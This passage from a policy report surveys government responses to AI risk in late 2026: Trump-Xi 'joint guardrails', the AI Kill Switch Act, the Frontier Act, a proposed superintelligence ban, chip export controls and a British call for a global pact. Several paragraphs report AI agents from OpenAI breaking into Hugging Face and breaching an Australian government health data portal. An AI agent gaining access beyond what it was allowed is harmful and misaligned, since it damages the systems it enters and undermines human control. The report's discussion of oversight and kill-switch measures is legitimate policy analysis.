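Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), an NPR report, describes this as a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China.

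This is the closest the administration came to what the employees requested. It accepted that the two leading AI powers should restrain the technology together, which Trump had seemed to rule out two months earlier. The guardrails could include pacing, but nobody has said that they do. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least minimal safeguards and had not gone into definitions, according to a Romanian account, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. WGCU found no information about when the two sides would negotiate the guardrails or how they would apply them.

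Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

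At the same time, the administration was trying to slow Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. Such controls affect the pace of development on only one side. It is unclear whether they make a joint agreement more likely. China might bargain to have them lifted, or it might conclude that Washington wants Chinese labs to slow down while American labs continue.

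It is impossible to establish whether the letter influenced Trump's change of tone. WGCU linked the announcement to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. In September he had also heard the heads of several labs call for a slowdown, and on 3 November his party had lost ground in the midterm elections. All of these events were more recent than the July letter, and most were harder for a president to ignore.

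### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, five days before the employees published their request. It is the bill that sounds most like an answer to the letter, but Nairametrics reports that its sponsors were responding to OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

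Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to slow down or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. Companies would also have to report incidents to the government.

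According to Asianet Newsable, which cites The Wall Street Journal, the bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of a lab that brings in $50 billion a year. A large lab that expected to win the race might consider the fine worth paying.

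Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the shutdown power as one for certain emergencies. That power would let the government act against a dangerous system, but not hold several labs to the same speed of development. If a lab's agents do much of its research, an official could also throttle them as a crude way to slow that research.

Other members of Congress proposed different powers over the following weeks:

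| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provision | What it would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act, introduced in July | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four others | Audits, and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict AI development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A safeguard that could also serve as a domestic brake |
| Superintelligence ban, announced on 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | A prohibition at a fixed level of capability |
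| Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | A safeguard |
| Kill-switch bill, proposed in September | Senator John Kennedy | Compulsory kill switches in AI models | A safeguard |

The Frontier Act comes closest to a pacing tool because its emergency power covers development itself. It also has support in both parties, from Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. However, the commerce secretary would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent to use the emergency power, and the signers wanted the ability to gain time before that point. The act would also leave foreign labs free to continue development.

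The Sanders and Casar proposal goes further than the letter because it would permanently ban some development, but less far because it would not limit how fast labs could move until they approached the banned level. The ban's reach would therefore depend on how superintelligence is defined. WLRN quotes a summary that defines it partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", but does not specify how many tasks a system must match people at before the ban applies.

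Legislators mostly cited the break-in to explain their bills. Gottheimer and Lawler, for instance, used it as their example of an attack that AI agents could launch unnoticed. Sanders made the clearest political use of the letter in August, when he demanded a "pause button", but he addressed the demand to companies, so it was not a US government response to the request for tools.

### The recess, the midterms and the November warnings

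House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that industries could regulate themselves and that rushed legislation would make America lose the race with China. The House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break that lasted until after the midterms. Congress passed no AI rules, although The Week reports that House Democrats demanded that Johnson cancel the break to pass them.

Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Business Times, wrote that sweeping Democratic election victories and growing public concern about AI had made safety laws more likely. The new members can't vote until they take their seats in January 2027, when bills still pending from the old Congress lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Trump can also veto whatever they pass, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

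That timetable angered Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, when Axios published the staff warnings of 24 November. He called waiting until next year "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Casar said that the American people "deserve to hear directly from these employees" and wanted Democrats to make oversight of the labs a priority. A hearing would be an unusually useful forum because a committee could ask named witnesses about the internal models that the anonymous sources described. How openly they could answer would depend partly on the confidentiality rules and whistleblower protections at issue in 2024.

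On 2 December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summed up the government's response in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* as no new laws and no real enforcement. They counted from the essay, but no federal pacing law passed between the letter and the essay either. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the column, also quotes Sacks's objection that the fixed costs of Amodei's plan do not suit the many small, customised models that businesses use. The plan covers only frontier companies, so the objection is stronger against a broader law.

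In early December, Congress was negotiating whether to add three export-control bills to defence legislation that had to pass by the end of the year. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, another would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI supported all three. The bills' immediate purpose is to hold China back, but chip tracking could also help inspectors verify a later agreement, as MIRI's draft treaty envisages. It was the only measure then under negotiation that might have provided part of a way to control the pace of AI development.

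### Britain and other governments

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed the call on 30 November and said he looked forward to working with governments to get the balance right. VandeHei and Allen do not mention a pacing mechanism in the pact or a connection to the employees' letter.

Burnham's call therefore offers a principle and perhaps a forum. Xi and Trump had both accepted versions of that principle by then, which suggests that it is easy to agree with. It is harder to apply, because every lab would say that its models are under human control. OpenAI would presumably have said so in early July, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A pact would need tests of control that outsiders could run and a rule for what a lab must do when it fails them.

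Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that Beijing wanted to continue its dialogue with Washington, but with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He was answering a question about the dialogue, not the letter. A UN process could include countries that the bilateral talks leave out, but it would have to satisfy many more governments.

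No foreign government is known to have cited *Pacing the Frontier*, which is unsurprising because the signers addressed only Washington. But an international effort needs other governments to want it too, and some have their own reasons to. Australia, for example, said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, according to VOA. A wider pact could warn Australia of a future breach, which the channel planned by the United States and China would not necessarily do.
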